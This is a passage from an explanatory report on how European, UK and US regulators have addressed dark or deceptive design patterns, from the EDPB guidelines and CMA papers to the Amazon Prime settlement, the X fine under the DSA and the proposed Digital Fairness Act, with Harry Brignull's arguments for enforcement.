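### The data protection guidelines

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, worked on dark patterns at the same time as the DSA's negotiators. It adopted a draft for consultation, *Guidelines 3/2022 on Dark patterns in social media platform interfaces*, on 14 March 2022. It adopted the final version, *Guidelines 03/2022 on deceptive design patterns in social media platform interfaces*, on 14 February 2023.

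The final version defines the patterns as interfaces and user journeys on social media that "attempt to influence users into making unintended, unwilling and potentially harmful decisions" about their personal data, often against the users' interests and in favour of the platform's. Because this definition covers attempts, it could include a trick that fools nobody, which is not a dark pattern in California.

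Authorities can penalise a pattern that meets the definition only if it breaches the GDPR, and the guidelines explain which GDPR duties each design puts at risk. One type, listed under the heading of overloading, is "continuous prompting". Arthur Cox's *The EDPB sheds light on the use of dark patterns* (2022) describes it as repeatedly asking users for data and offering arguments for providing it. A social network might ask for a phone number at every login, with a new reason each time. The GDPR allows a company to collect only the data it needs for its purpose, so the network would have to justify asking for the number. If it relies on consent, the consent must be freely given, and a user who enters the number on the tenth request to stop the prompts has a good argument that it was not. The network must also be able to show that it complied.

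The guidelines sort sixteen types into six categories. CNIL's *Typology of deceptive patterns practices* (2026) still uses this scheme. The last column gives the closest names in Brignull's catalogue.

| Category | What the design does | EDPB types | Nearest names from Brignull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overloading | Buries users in requests, information or options | Continuous prompting, privacy maze, too many options | None |
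| Skipping | Makes users forget or overlook data protection | Deceptive snugness (intrusive settings switched on by default), look over there | Misdirection |
| Stirring | Sways users through emotion or visual cues | Emotional steering, hidden in plain sight | Confirm shaming, misdirection |
| Obstructing | Blocks or slows users who want information or control | Dead end, longer than necessary, misleading action | Roach motel |
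| Fickle | Makes the interface inconsistent and unclear | Lacking hierarchy, decontextualising, inconsistent interface, language discontinuity | None |
| Left in the dark | Leaves users unsure what happens to their data | Conflicting information, ambiguous wording or information | Trick questions |

None of the sixteen names comes from Brignull, and the patterns they describe match his only loosely. His shopping tricks, such as hidden costs and sneak into basket, have no counterpart because the guidelines concern data, not prices. The whole list could be read as a breakdown of "privacy Zuckering", his single name for tricking people into sharing too much. Neither the definition nor the list of categories mentions him.

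A group of researchers based at the University of Luxembourg objected to the draft's new vocabulary. *Feedback to the Guidelines 3/2022* (Botes, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2022) says that the draft gave no reason for its names and that "a brand-new nomenclature is unjustified". It recommends the 2018 scheme by Gray and colleagues, with "obstruction" in place of the draft's "hindering" and "preselection" in place of "deceptive snugness". The final version has "obstructing" but keeps "deceptive snugness". The group also objected to calling a "user experience" a dark pattern, because an experience depends on the person having it, and the final version has "user journeys" instead. One of the group, Cristiana Santos of Utrecht University, has also worked on Brignull's website, which seems to be the consultation's closest link to him. The first ten responses on the EDPB's page include ones from BEUC,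 noyb, Meta and the advertising trade group IAB Europe, but none in his name.

Not all the criticisms led to changes. Botes and colleagues asked whether a decision had to be unintended, unwilling and potentially harmful, or whether one of the three was enough. The final definition keeps the same wording and leaves the question open.

### Two changes of name

Between the draft and the final version the EDPB also stopped saying "dark patterns". Brignull had dropped the term at about the same time.

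| | Brignull's website | EDPB guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| New term | Deceptive patterns, short for "manipulative, deceptive and coercive patterns" | Deceptive design patterns |
| Date of change | By 28 April 2022 | Between 14 March 2022 and 14 February 2023 |
| Who asked for it | The World Wide Web Foundation's Tech Policy Design Lab | The same foundation, with Access Now and Simply Secure |
| Stated reason | To avoid negative associations and stereotypes | To address comments from the consultation |

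Critics of the old term objected that it equates "dark" with "bad". Jaursch traces this objection to the designer Kat Zhou at the FTC's workshop in April 2021 and to a Mozilla article the following month, which already used "deceptive design patterns". The Web Foundation (2021), a charity co-founded by the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee, then renamed its project on the subject for the same reason. Brignull followed the foundation, by his own account. An older version of the history on his site, also headed *About us*, names Kaushalya Gupta, who led the foundation's project, as one of the people who advised him to change.

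In *Comments to the EDPB consultation on Guidelines 3/2022 on dark patterns*, dated 2 May 2022, Access Now, Simply Secure and the World Wide Web Foundation asked the board to limit its use of "dark patterns" and prefer "deceptive design". They quoted Brignull's definition in a footnote and pointed out that he had given up the phrase he coined. Four days later, Gupta (2022) repeated the request in *Toward a future of trusted design* and welcomed Brignull's decision. The board's announcement of the final guidelines, reproduced in EFDPO's *EDPB publishes three guidelines following public consultation*, listed the new term among the changes made in response to comments.

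The board did not say whose comments led to the change of name, but there is good evidence that it used this submission. The three groups had also proposed a rewritten definition. Its phrase "attempts to influence users into making" and its clause about decisions against users' best interests and in favour of the platform's both reappear almost word for word in the final text. The groups therefore probably influenced the change of name as well. Whether Brignull's example made any difference to the board is unknown. His change was one supporting point in a request that the foundation would have had reason to make without him.

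The DSA's negotiators kept the old term. Jaursch had advised them to replace it, partly because much deceptive design happens in plain view.

### The CMA's neutral term

In April 2022 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition and consumer regulator, published a discussion paper titled *Online Choice Architecture* (2022). The title uses "choice architecture", a behavioural economics term for how someone presents a set of options, instead of "dark patterns". The paper came from the authority's data and technology unit, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA's Approach to Online Choice Architecture* (2022), and it was not formal guidance.

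The CMA wanted a neutral term because the same technique can help or harm. A computer that arrives with its security settings switched on protects people who would never have found the menu. A default that enrols the same people in a paid antivirus subscription may sell them something they don't need. The CMA also declined to separate deliberate from accidental designs, since "the impact is often the same, regardless of intention". It divides 21 practices into three groups:

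- **Choice structure** is how a business arranges the options. The ten practices here include defaults, ranking and "sludge", which means needless friction such as a long cancellation process.
- **Choice information** is what a business tells people about the options. The five practices here include complex language and drip pricing, in which the full price appears only late in the purchase.
- **Choice pressure** works through indirect influences. The six practices here include scarcity claims, reminders and personalisation.

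The paper marks only eight of the 21 practices as usually or always harmful. It also rates the evidence for each one, which Brignull's catalogue never did. For example, the evidence was strong for defaults, ranking and drip pricing, but there was little on how businesses might misuse customers' commitments.

The CMA credits Brignull in a footnote with coining "dark patterns" and links to his site at its new address. In the main text, it treats dark patterns as one of three overlapping ideas, alongside sludge and "dark nudges", and describes them as "(deliberately) manipulative". The CMA's own concept is broader because it also covers helpful designs and accidental ones. Even so, some of Brignull's types fall outside its scheme. In friend spam, for example, an app messages a user's contacts without permission, so the user has no choice that the design could distort.

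The scheme draws mainly on a 2016 classification by the behavioural researchers Münscher, Vetter and Scheuerle. The paper names Lauren Willis and Eric Johnson as its outside reviewers and does not list Brignull as a contributor. The scheme still includes many of the tricks Brignull catalogued, under other labels. "Hidden costs" becomes drip pricing, and "sneak into basket" becomes one of several "forced outcomes", some of which UK law had already banned.

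The CMA's explanation of why competition does not get rid of such designs was similar to Brignull's in 2011, but drew on economic research. A company that states its full price at the start looks more expensive than a rival that hides part of it, and if enough customers fail to notice, the honest company loses sales. Others then copy the rival. The CMA added that people may be swayed even by a technique they recognise, which is a problem for any remedy that relies on exposure. It went beyond Brignull by also treating these designs as a competition problem, because a dominant company can use defaults and rankings to keep rivals out.

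### The joint paper with the data protection regulator

In 2023 the CMA and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, applied the same approach to personal data in *Harmful design in digital markets*. The paper covers five practices: harmful nudges and sludge, confirm shaming, biased framing, bundled consent and default settings. Confirm shaming is a name from Brignull's catalogue, and a footnote cites his site's page on it. The same passage cites studies by Mathur and colleagues and by Luguri and Strahilevitz as evidence of its effects. The paper's general term is still "online choice architecture".

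The ICO considered a pop-up that offers a discount in return for an email address and phone number, and that customers can refuse only by clicking "Nahh, I hate savings". It concluded that consent obtained this way is unlikely to be freely given, and that the practice is "almost always likely" to infringe British data protection law. In 2022, FTC commissioner Noah Phillips had used almost the same example to show that a dark pattern could be lawful in the United States. Both positions can be right, because the test under Section 5 of the FTC Act is whether the message misled or injured the customer, whereas the UK GDPR requires consent to be freely given.

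The paper also says the ICO expects any cookie banner with an "Accept all" button to have an equally prominent "Reject all" on the same screen. The two regulators cite a study by Soe, Nordberg and colleagues (2020) of the cookie notices of 300 news outlets. Every site let visitors accept with one click, but only 15 let them refuse with one, and about half required 10 to 12 clicks to turn everything off.

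## Brignull's case for enforced law and the enforcement record, 2023 to 2026

By 2023 Brignull no longer believed that designers could end dark patterns by themselves. In his book of that year, *Deceptive Patterns*, the chapter *Our attempts so far have not been successful* reviews the failed remedies, and *The crucial role of regulation* explains why companies respond to penalties (both chapters are on deceptive.design). He still called codes of ethics and education "clearly necessary", but said they could not solve the problem alone. He also wrote that "regulations on their own are not enough", since authorities have to enforce them so that companies see their competitors paying penalties.

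### Why the profit survives

Brignull writes that chief executives want more sales and do not set out to use dark patterns. He sees dark patterns as a by-product of that aim, "a rational response to an under-regulated and under-enforced marketplace". This explanation fits his 2011 account of A/B testing better than his early definition of dark patterns, which required intent.

Dark patterns may not be profitable in the long run. *Bridge Over Troubled Water* (Eßmeyer, Gunawan and colleagues) cites several studies in which such designs left users less satisfied or less trusting of the brand. If the lost customers cost more than the designs earn, a far-sighted company would drop them without any law. But in one of those studies, Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, only the aggressive screens made people noticeably angry. Lost trust also shows up later than extra sales, so a short A/B test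 will probably miss it.

Brignull then argues that the usual remedies don't make dark patterns less profitable. Bodies such as the Association for Computing Machinery and the User Experience Professionals Association now have codes that directly or indirectly forbid dark patterns, but the technology industry generally ignores these codes. Universities have taught design ethics for years, and he regards "bright patterns", model designs that treat users fairly, as more teaching material. He thinks making bright patterns compulsory would stop companies from improving their products, so he would require them only at moments of high risk, as the law already does with the standard documents that come with a mortgage or loan.

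He also gives up most of his old hopes for naming and shaming. Many victims never notice a small charge, some blame themselves, and others don't think a few dollars is worth a complaint. The best-hidden tricks are therefore the least likely to attract publicity. He still considers shaming useful because many complaints together can bring in regulators and law firms.

### The risk matrix as a sum

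Brignull argues that companies respond to penalties through their lawyers. In-house lawyers often use a risk matrix, which plots the probability of a bad outcome against its severity. His example has five levels of each, from "low" to "certain" and from "insignificant" to "catastrophic", and rates each combination from green to red. If a dark pattern is rated red, the lawyers warn their employer, who then has a good reason to stop using it.

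The grid's reasoning also applies to amounts of money. The expected yearly cost of a trick is the chance of a penalty that year multiplied by the size of the penalty. In the invented figures below, a confusing cancellation process earns a company an extra €4 million a year.

| Invented case | Chance of a penalty each year | Size of penalty | Expected yearly cost | Gain after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
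| Small penalties, rare cases | 2% | €10 million | €0.2 million | €3.8 million |
| Large penalties, rare cases | 2% | €100 million | €2 million | €2 million |
| Small penalties, frequent cases | 20% | €10 million | €2 million | €2 million |
| Large penalties, frequent cases | 20% | €100 million | €20 million | −€16 million |

In this example, the trick stays profitable even if either number rises tenfold. With a €100 million penalty, the company breaks even when the yearly chance of a penalty reaches 4%. A legislature that raises the maximum fine but hires no more investigators may therefore change very little. The calculation also explains why Brignull wants enforcement to be visible. A lawyer has to estimate the chance of a penalty, and a penalty against a competitor is good evidence.

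The argument's weakest assumption is that companies reason this way. Brignull concedes that risk matrices are most popular in finance, healthcare and energy, and less popular in e-commerce, where he found many of his original examples. He replies that businesses that ignore legal risk will probably get into trouble eventually, but that is true only if someone investigates them.

Rossi and Parkin (2026), in *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, interviewed nine practitioners who worked in or alongside EU regulatory bodies. Regulators can pursue comparatively few cases across the internet, and each case needs solid evidence that a company broke a particular legal provision. The interviews suggest that an ordinary website is unlikely to be investigated soon, but nine interviews can't provide a percentage for the table.

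### The advertising industry's consent framework

Brignull's main evidence against self-regulation is the Transparency and Consent Framework, a voluntary standard from the trade group IAB Europe, whose members profit from tracking users. IAB Europe created the framework when EU law was about to require users' consent to tracking. Under the framework, websites could buy ready-made consent screens from suppliers called consent management platforms.

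These suppliers had two conflicting aims. Brignull quotes a 2021 paper by Cristiana Santos and colleagues, who collected the suppliers' advertising. OneTrust, for example, said that its product could "optimize consent rates while ensuring compliance". Brignull also reproduces a consent screen built for the first version of the framework. Users could agree with one click at any step. To refuse, they had to click "Learn More", then "Manage partners", and then open each company in a long list and opt out separately.

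The Belgian data protection authority found in February 2022 that the framework breached the GDPR and fined IAB Europe €250,000. IAB Europe appealed, and the Belgian court put questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which answered them in March 2024. In May 2025 the Belgian court annulled the authority's decision on procedural grounds but upheld the fine. It also confirmed that IAB Europe shares responsibility for the stored record of each user's choices, though not for everything advertisers later do with the data.

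The case supports Brignull's view that an industry will not write rules against its own income, but it is weaker evidence that enforcement works. A fine of €250,000, shared among hundreds of member companies, would rank near the "insignificant" end of his matrix, and the appeals were about who controlled the data, not the design of the buttons. The website deceptive.design also presents the framework's second version as a response to the fine and to complaints from the privacy group noyb, but IAB Europe had already released that version in 2019. Researchers still found dark patterns in screens built under it.

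### Work-arounds, codes and the laws already in force

In 2011 Brignull doubted regulation because companies could find so many ways around it. The book does not fully answer that concern, and newer software has made it more serious. *Beyond Clicks and Tricks*, a public discussion (Brignull, Leiser and Stribley, 2026), covered AI systems that adapt their prompts to each user's behaviour. A subscription service could, for example, show a tedious cancellation process only to customers who had given up on long forms before, while an investigator with a new account would see a simple one.

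Mark Leiser, a legal scholar who works on Brignull's website, pressed this point in a letter to the European Commission. He wrote that if a new law only lists forbidden dark patterns, platforms will "comply at the surface and compete below it", moving the manipulation into ranking algorithms and pricing. *EU Parliament Debates Digital Fairness Act Consultation*, from the Digital Fairness Act newsletter, summarises the letter. A general ban based on effects is harder to evade than a list, but an authority would need the company's internal records to prove a breach, since no single screenshot would show it.

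Brignull may also have dismissed codes of ethics too early. The Commission's guidance on the UCPD allows the directive's "professional diligence" standard to include principles from codes of conduct. Brignull says it would be "a game changer" if a court read a design code into the directive this way, though he knew of no such ruling in 2023. Such a ruling would make his 2010 remedy part of the enforced law he now prefers, without requiring a professional body to punish its members.

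Industry groups object that Europe has enough law already. In *Addressing dark patterns in a targeted manner* (2025), the German Association of the Digital Economy (BVDW) described the existing framework as "sufficient for the time being". It blamed unclear responsibilities and inconsistent, sometimes hesitant enforcement. It agrees with Brignull about the enforcement. The association also credits him with the term "dark patterns" and, as he did in 2010, treats the intention to manipulate as crucial. The UCPD does not.

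Andrews and Pruska (2026), in *Digital manipulation*, accept that overlapping rules are a fair concern but give two reasons for new ones. First, the law's "average consumer" is rational and informed, which fits poorly with interfaces built to exploit habits and haste. Second, Article 25 of the DSA contains exclusions. Early in 2026 a German appeal court held that a consumer organisation could not use the DSA against alleged dark patterns on a ticketing website. The organisation appealed to the Federal Court of Justice. The ruling shows a gap in the DSA but does not make the website's conduct lawful, because the UCPD could still apply.

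### An expert witness and a list of cases

Brignull has acted on his own argument by working as an expert witness in lawsuits over dark patterns, particularly those about subscriptions and cancellation, according to deceptive.design's *Dr Harry Brignull*. The Deceptive Patterns site lists two of the cases. By its figures, *Nichols v. Noom*, a class action against a weight-loss app, settled for $56 million, and the FTC's case against Publishers Clearing House, a sweepstakes company, settled for $18.5 million. The settlements don't show how much his evidence contributed.

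He also worked with Leiser, Santos and Kosha Doshi to rebuild his website around the law. Brignull explains in *Epilogue* that a reader who looks up a type of dark pattern should find the US or EU laws it breaks, the cases against companies that used it and the size of the fines. In 2010 the site had suggested that designers warn clients about "unwanted bad press". Now a designer can show an employer what other companies paid, making the argument in what Brignull calls "the language of risk and balance sheets".

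The change probably also makes the site more useful to regulators. The practitioners Rossi and Parkin interviewed needed tools that connect an interface to a legal violation, which researchers' catalogues of dark patterns did not provide. A name such as "roach motel" identifies a trick, but an investigator still has to find the article of law it breaches.

### Amazon Prime and the cancellation rule

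The largest American case, against Amazon, began with complaints from campaigners. More than four years before the settlement, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Norwegian Consumer Council and the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue criticized how Amazon ran Prime, its paid membership. EPIC's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (2025) says that the FTC based its case on those practices. EPIC has an interest in claiming credit, but the sequence matches Brignull's account, in which publicity matters because it leads to enforcement.

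The FTC began investigating Amazon Prime in 2021 and sued Amazon in 2023. It alleged that some buttons completed a purchase without clearly stating that they also started a membership. To cancel, customers had to confirm their decision on three pages. Amazon internally called this process "Iliad", after the epic about the long siege of Troy. The FTC alleged that the company's leadership had slowed or rejected changes to make cancelling easier.

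Amazon settled on 25 September 2025, a few days into the trial. It agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty, the largest in the FTC's history, and $1.5 billion in refunds (Ho, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations*). It admitted no wrongdoing. The order requires Amazon to offer a clear way to decline Prime, without wording such as "No thanks, I don't want free shipping", and a cancellation process that is not difficult, costly, confusing or slow.

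Lake reports in *Amazon is cutting checks to millions of customers* that Amazon had paid more than $845 million in refunds by September 2026. That month a federal court approved a revised order that makes millions more customers eligible and raises the maximum refund from $51 to $200. Some customers will get the extra money only if the total accepted by February 2027 is below a set threshold. Payments continue until April 2027.

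The settlement was large, but it equals about a fifth of the more than $12 billion Amazon took in from subscriptions in one quarter of 2025. That figure also includes its music and e-book services. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the revenue came from unwanted memberships, so the comparison does not prove that the practice was profitable.

The penalty itself also seems not to have changed Amazon's behaviour. Ho reports that Amazon said it needed to make no further changes and only had to keep the sign-up and cancellation processes it had introduced in recent years. If so, Amazon made those changes before it paid anything. The threat of a case may well have prompted them, since the FTC was already investigating and European authorities had obtained simpler cancellation in 2022. The order's main effect on Amazon's conduct is to stop it from reversing the changes.

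The FTC brought the case under ROSCA, the 2010 statute on online subscriptions, which helps the argument that existing law is enough. In October 2024 the commission adopted a more detailed "click to cancel" rule to make recurring subscriptions easier to end. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, as Public Citizen's *FTC restarts rulemaking on subscription practices* recounts, and a federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, just before it would have taken effect.

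The court objected to the FTC's procedure, holding that the agency had skipped a preliminary regulatory analysis that the law required, according to Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur*. In February 2026 the FTC formally restored the older version of its rule. On 11 March it restarted the rulemaking by asking for public comments, due by 13 April, on whether to amend that version, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). Some local governments have moved faster. Since 1 October 2026, New York City has required subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start, according to Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett (2026), *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*.

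### The X decision and the CMA's fining powers

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. One of the three breaches was the deceptive design of X's blue tick, which users had come to read as proof of an account's identity. X sold the tick to anyone who paid, without meaningfully checking who they were. The fine also covered breaches concerning X's advertising records and researchers' access to data. The tick misled everyone who read a post, as well as the people who bought it, and Article 25 can still apply to this type of deception despite its exclusions.

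The Commission has also acted against designs that hold people's attention. On 6 February 2026 it issued preliminary findings that TikTok's "addictive design" breached the DSA. Andrews and Pruska note that some legal commentators doubt whether the DSA gives the Commission a basis for this action, because the act mentions addictive design only in its recitals.

In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 changed both sides of Brignull's matrix. The CMA previously had to take companies to court over breaches of consumer law. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide itself whether a company broke the law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In November 2025 it opened its first eight cases under these powers. They involved the ticket sites StubHub and viagogo, the AA and BSM driving schools, Gold's Gym, and the retailers Wayfair, Appliances Direct and Marks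 Electrical.

The CMA was investigating fees added late in a purchase, misleading time limits on sales and extras that customers got unless they opted out. Brignull's site had listed the late fees and opt-out extras in 2010 as "hidden costs" and "sneak into basket". Opening a case does not establish a breach or impose a penalty, but it shows mid-sized companies that the authority's interest extends beyond the technology giants. Brignull's argument depends on this sort of signal.

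### Whether dark patterns became rarer

The evidence on prevalence is thin. In June 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom published an investigation of Snapchat, Facebook, TikTok, Shein, Zalando and Booking.com. The group's researcher Mohanlal reports in *Platforms still use manipulative design despite DSA rules* that the investigation found manipulative design on all six. Snapchat asked users every few days to turn notifications back on after they had turned them off. Deleting a Facebook account was much harder than creating one.

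Mohanlal counts the cookie banners on Facebook and Zalando as potential violations of Article 25 of the DSA, but they probably fall under the article's exclusion for practices covered by the GDPR. The clothing retailer Shein is a better example of weak enforcement. It showed fake countdown timers and claims that items had almost sold out. EU law has blacklisted false time limits since 2005, and consumer authorities had already warned Shein about its practices.

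The investigation covered six companies at one point in time, so it can't show whether dark patterns had become more or less common. Eßmeyer and colleagues also describe continued widespread use, and Rossi and Parkin write that the designs persist, but neither paper follows the same websites before and after a penalty. A study that did would be the best test of Brignull's argument. The record so far contains large penalties and a few changed screens, but no good evidence that dark patterns have become less common overall.

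### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would meet several of the objections to the existing rules. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would repeal the UCPD and carry its substance over into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The Commission can only enforce rules that apply directly. Under the regulation, it could investigate the largest cross-border cases itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

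Article 10 would ban interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The wording is close to the DSA's, but the ban would cover every trader with an online interface, including the ticketing website in the German case and the airlines and gyms in Brignull's first catalogue. An annex lists dark patterns that would always be unfair. Euronews counted ten, including false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). The Commission could add to the list without new legislation.

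The act would also settle a question Brignull left open in 2011, whether a free trial with clear terms but no reminder is dishonest. Companies could not turn a trial into a paid subscription unless the customer actively accepted, and they would have to send renewal reminders. Every online subscription would need a termination button, one of the few cases where the law would require something like a bright pattern.

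Article 29 of the proposal would also address work-arounds by banning any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital fairness rules. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the power to update the blacklist but want it to cover offline practices as well. Santos, from Brignull's website, is a co-author.

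The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer harm a year, including the value of lost time, but this depends on companies complying. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), writing for the campaign group European Digital Rights in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it still leaves too much of the work to users. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the act enters into force. Until then, the UCPD remains the main EU law against dark patterns in selling to consumers.
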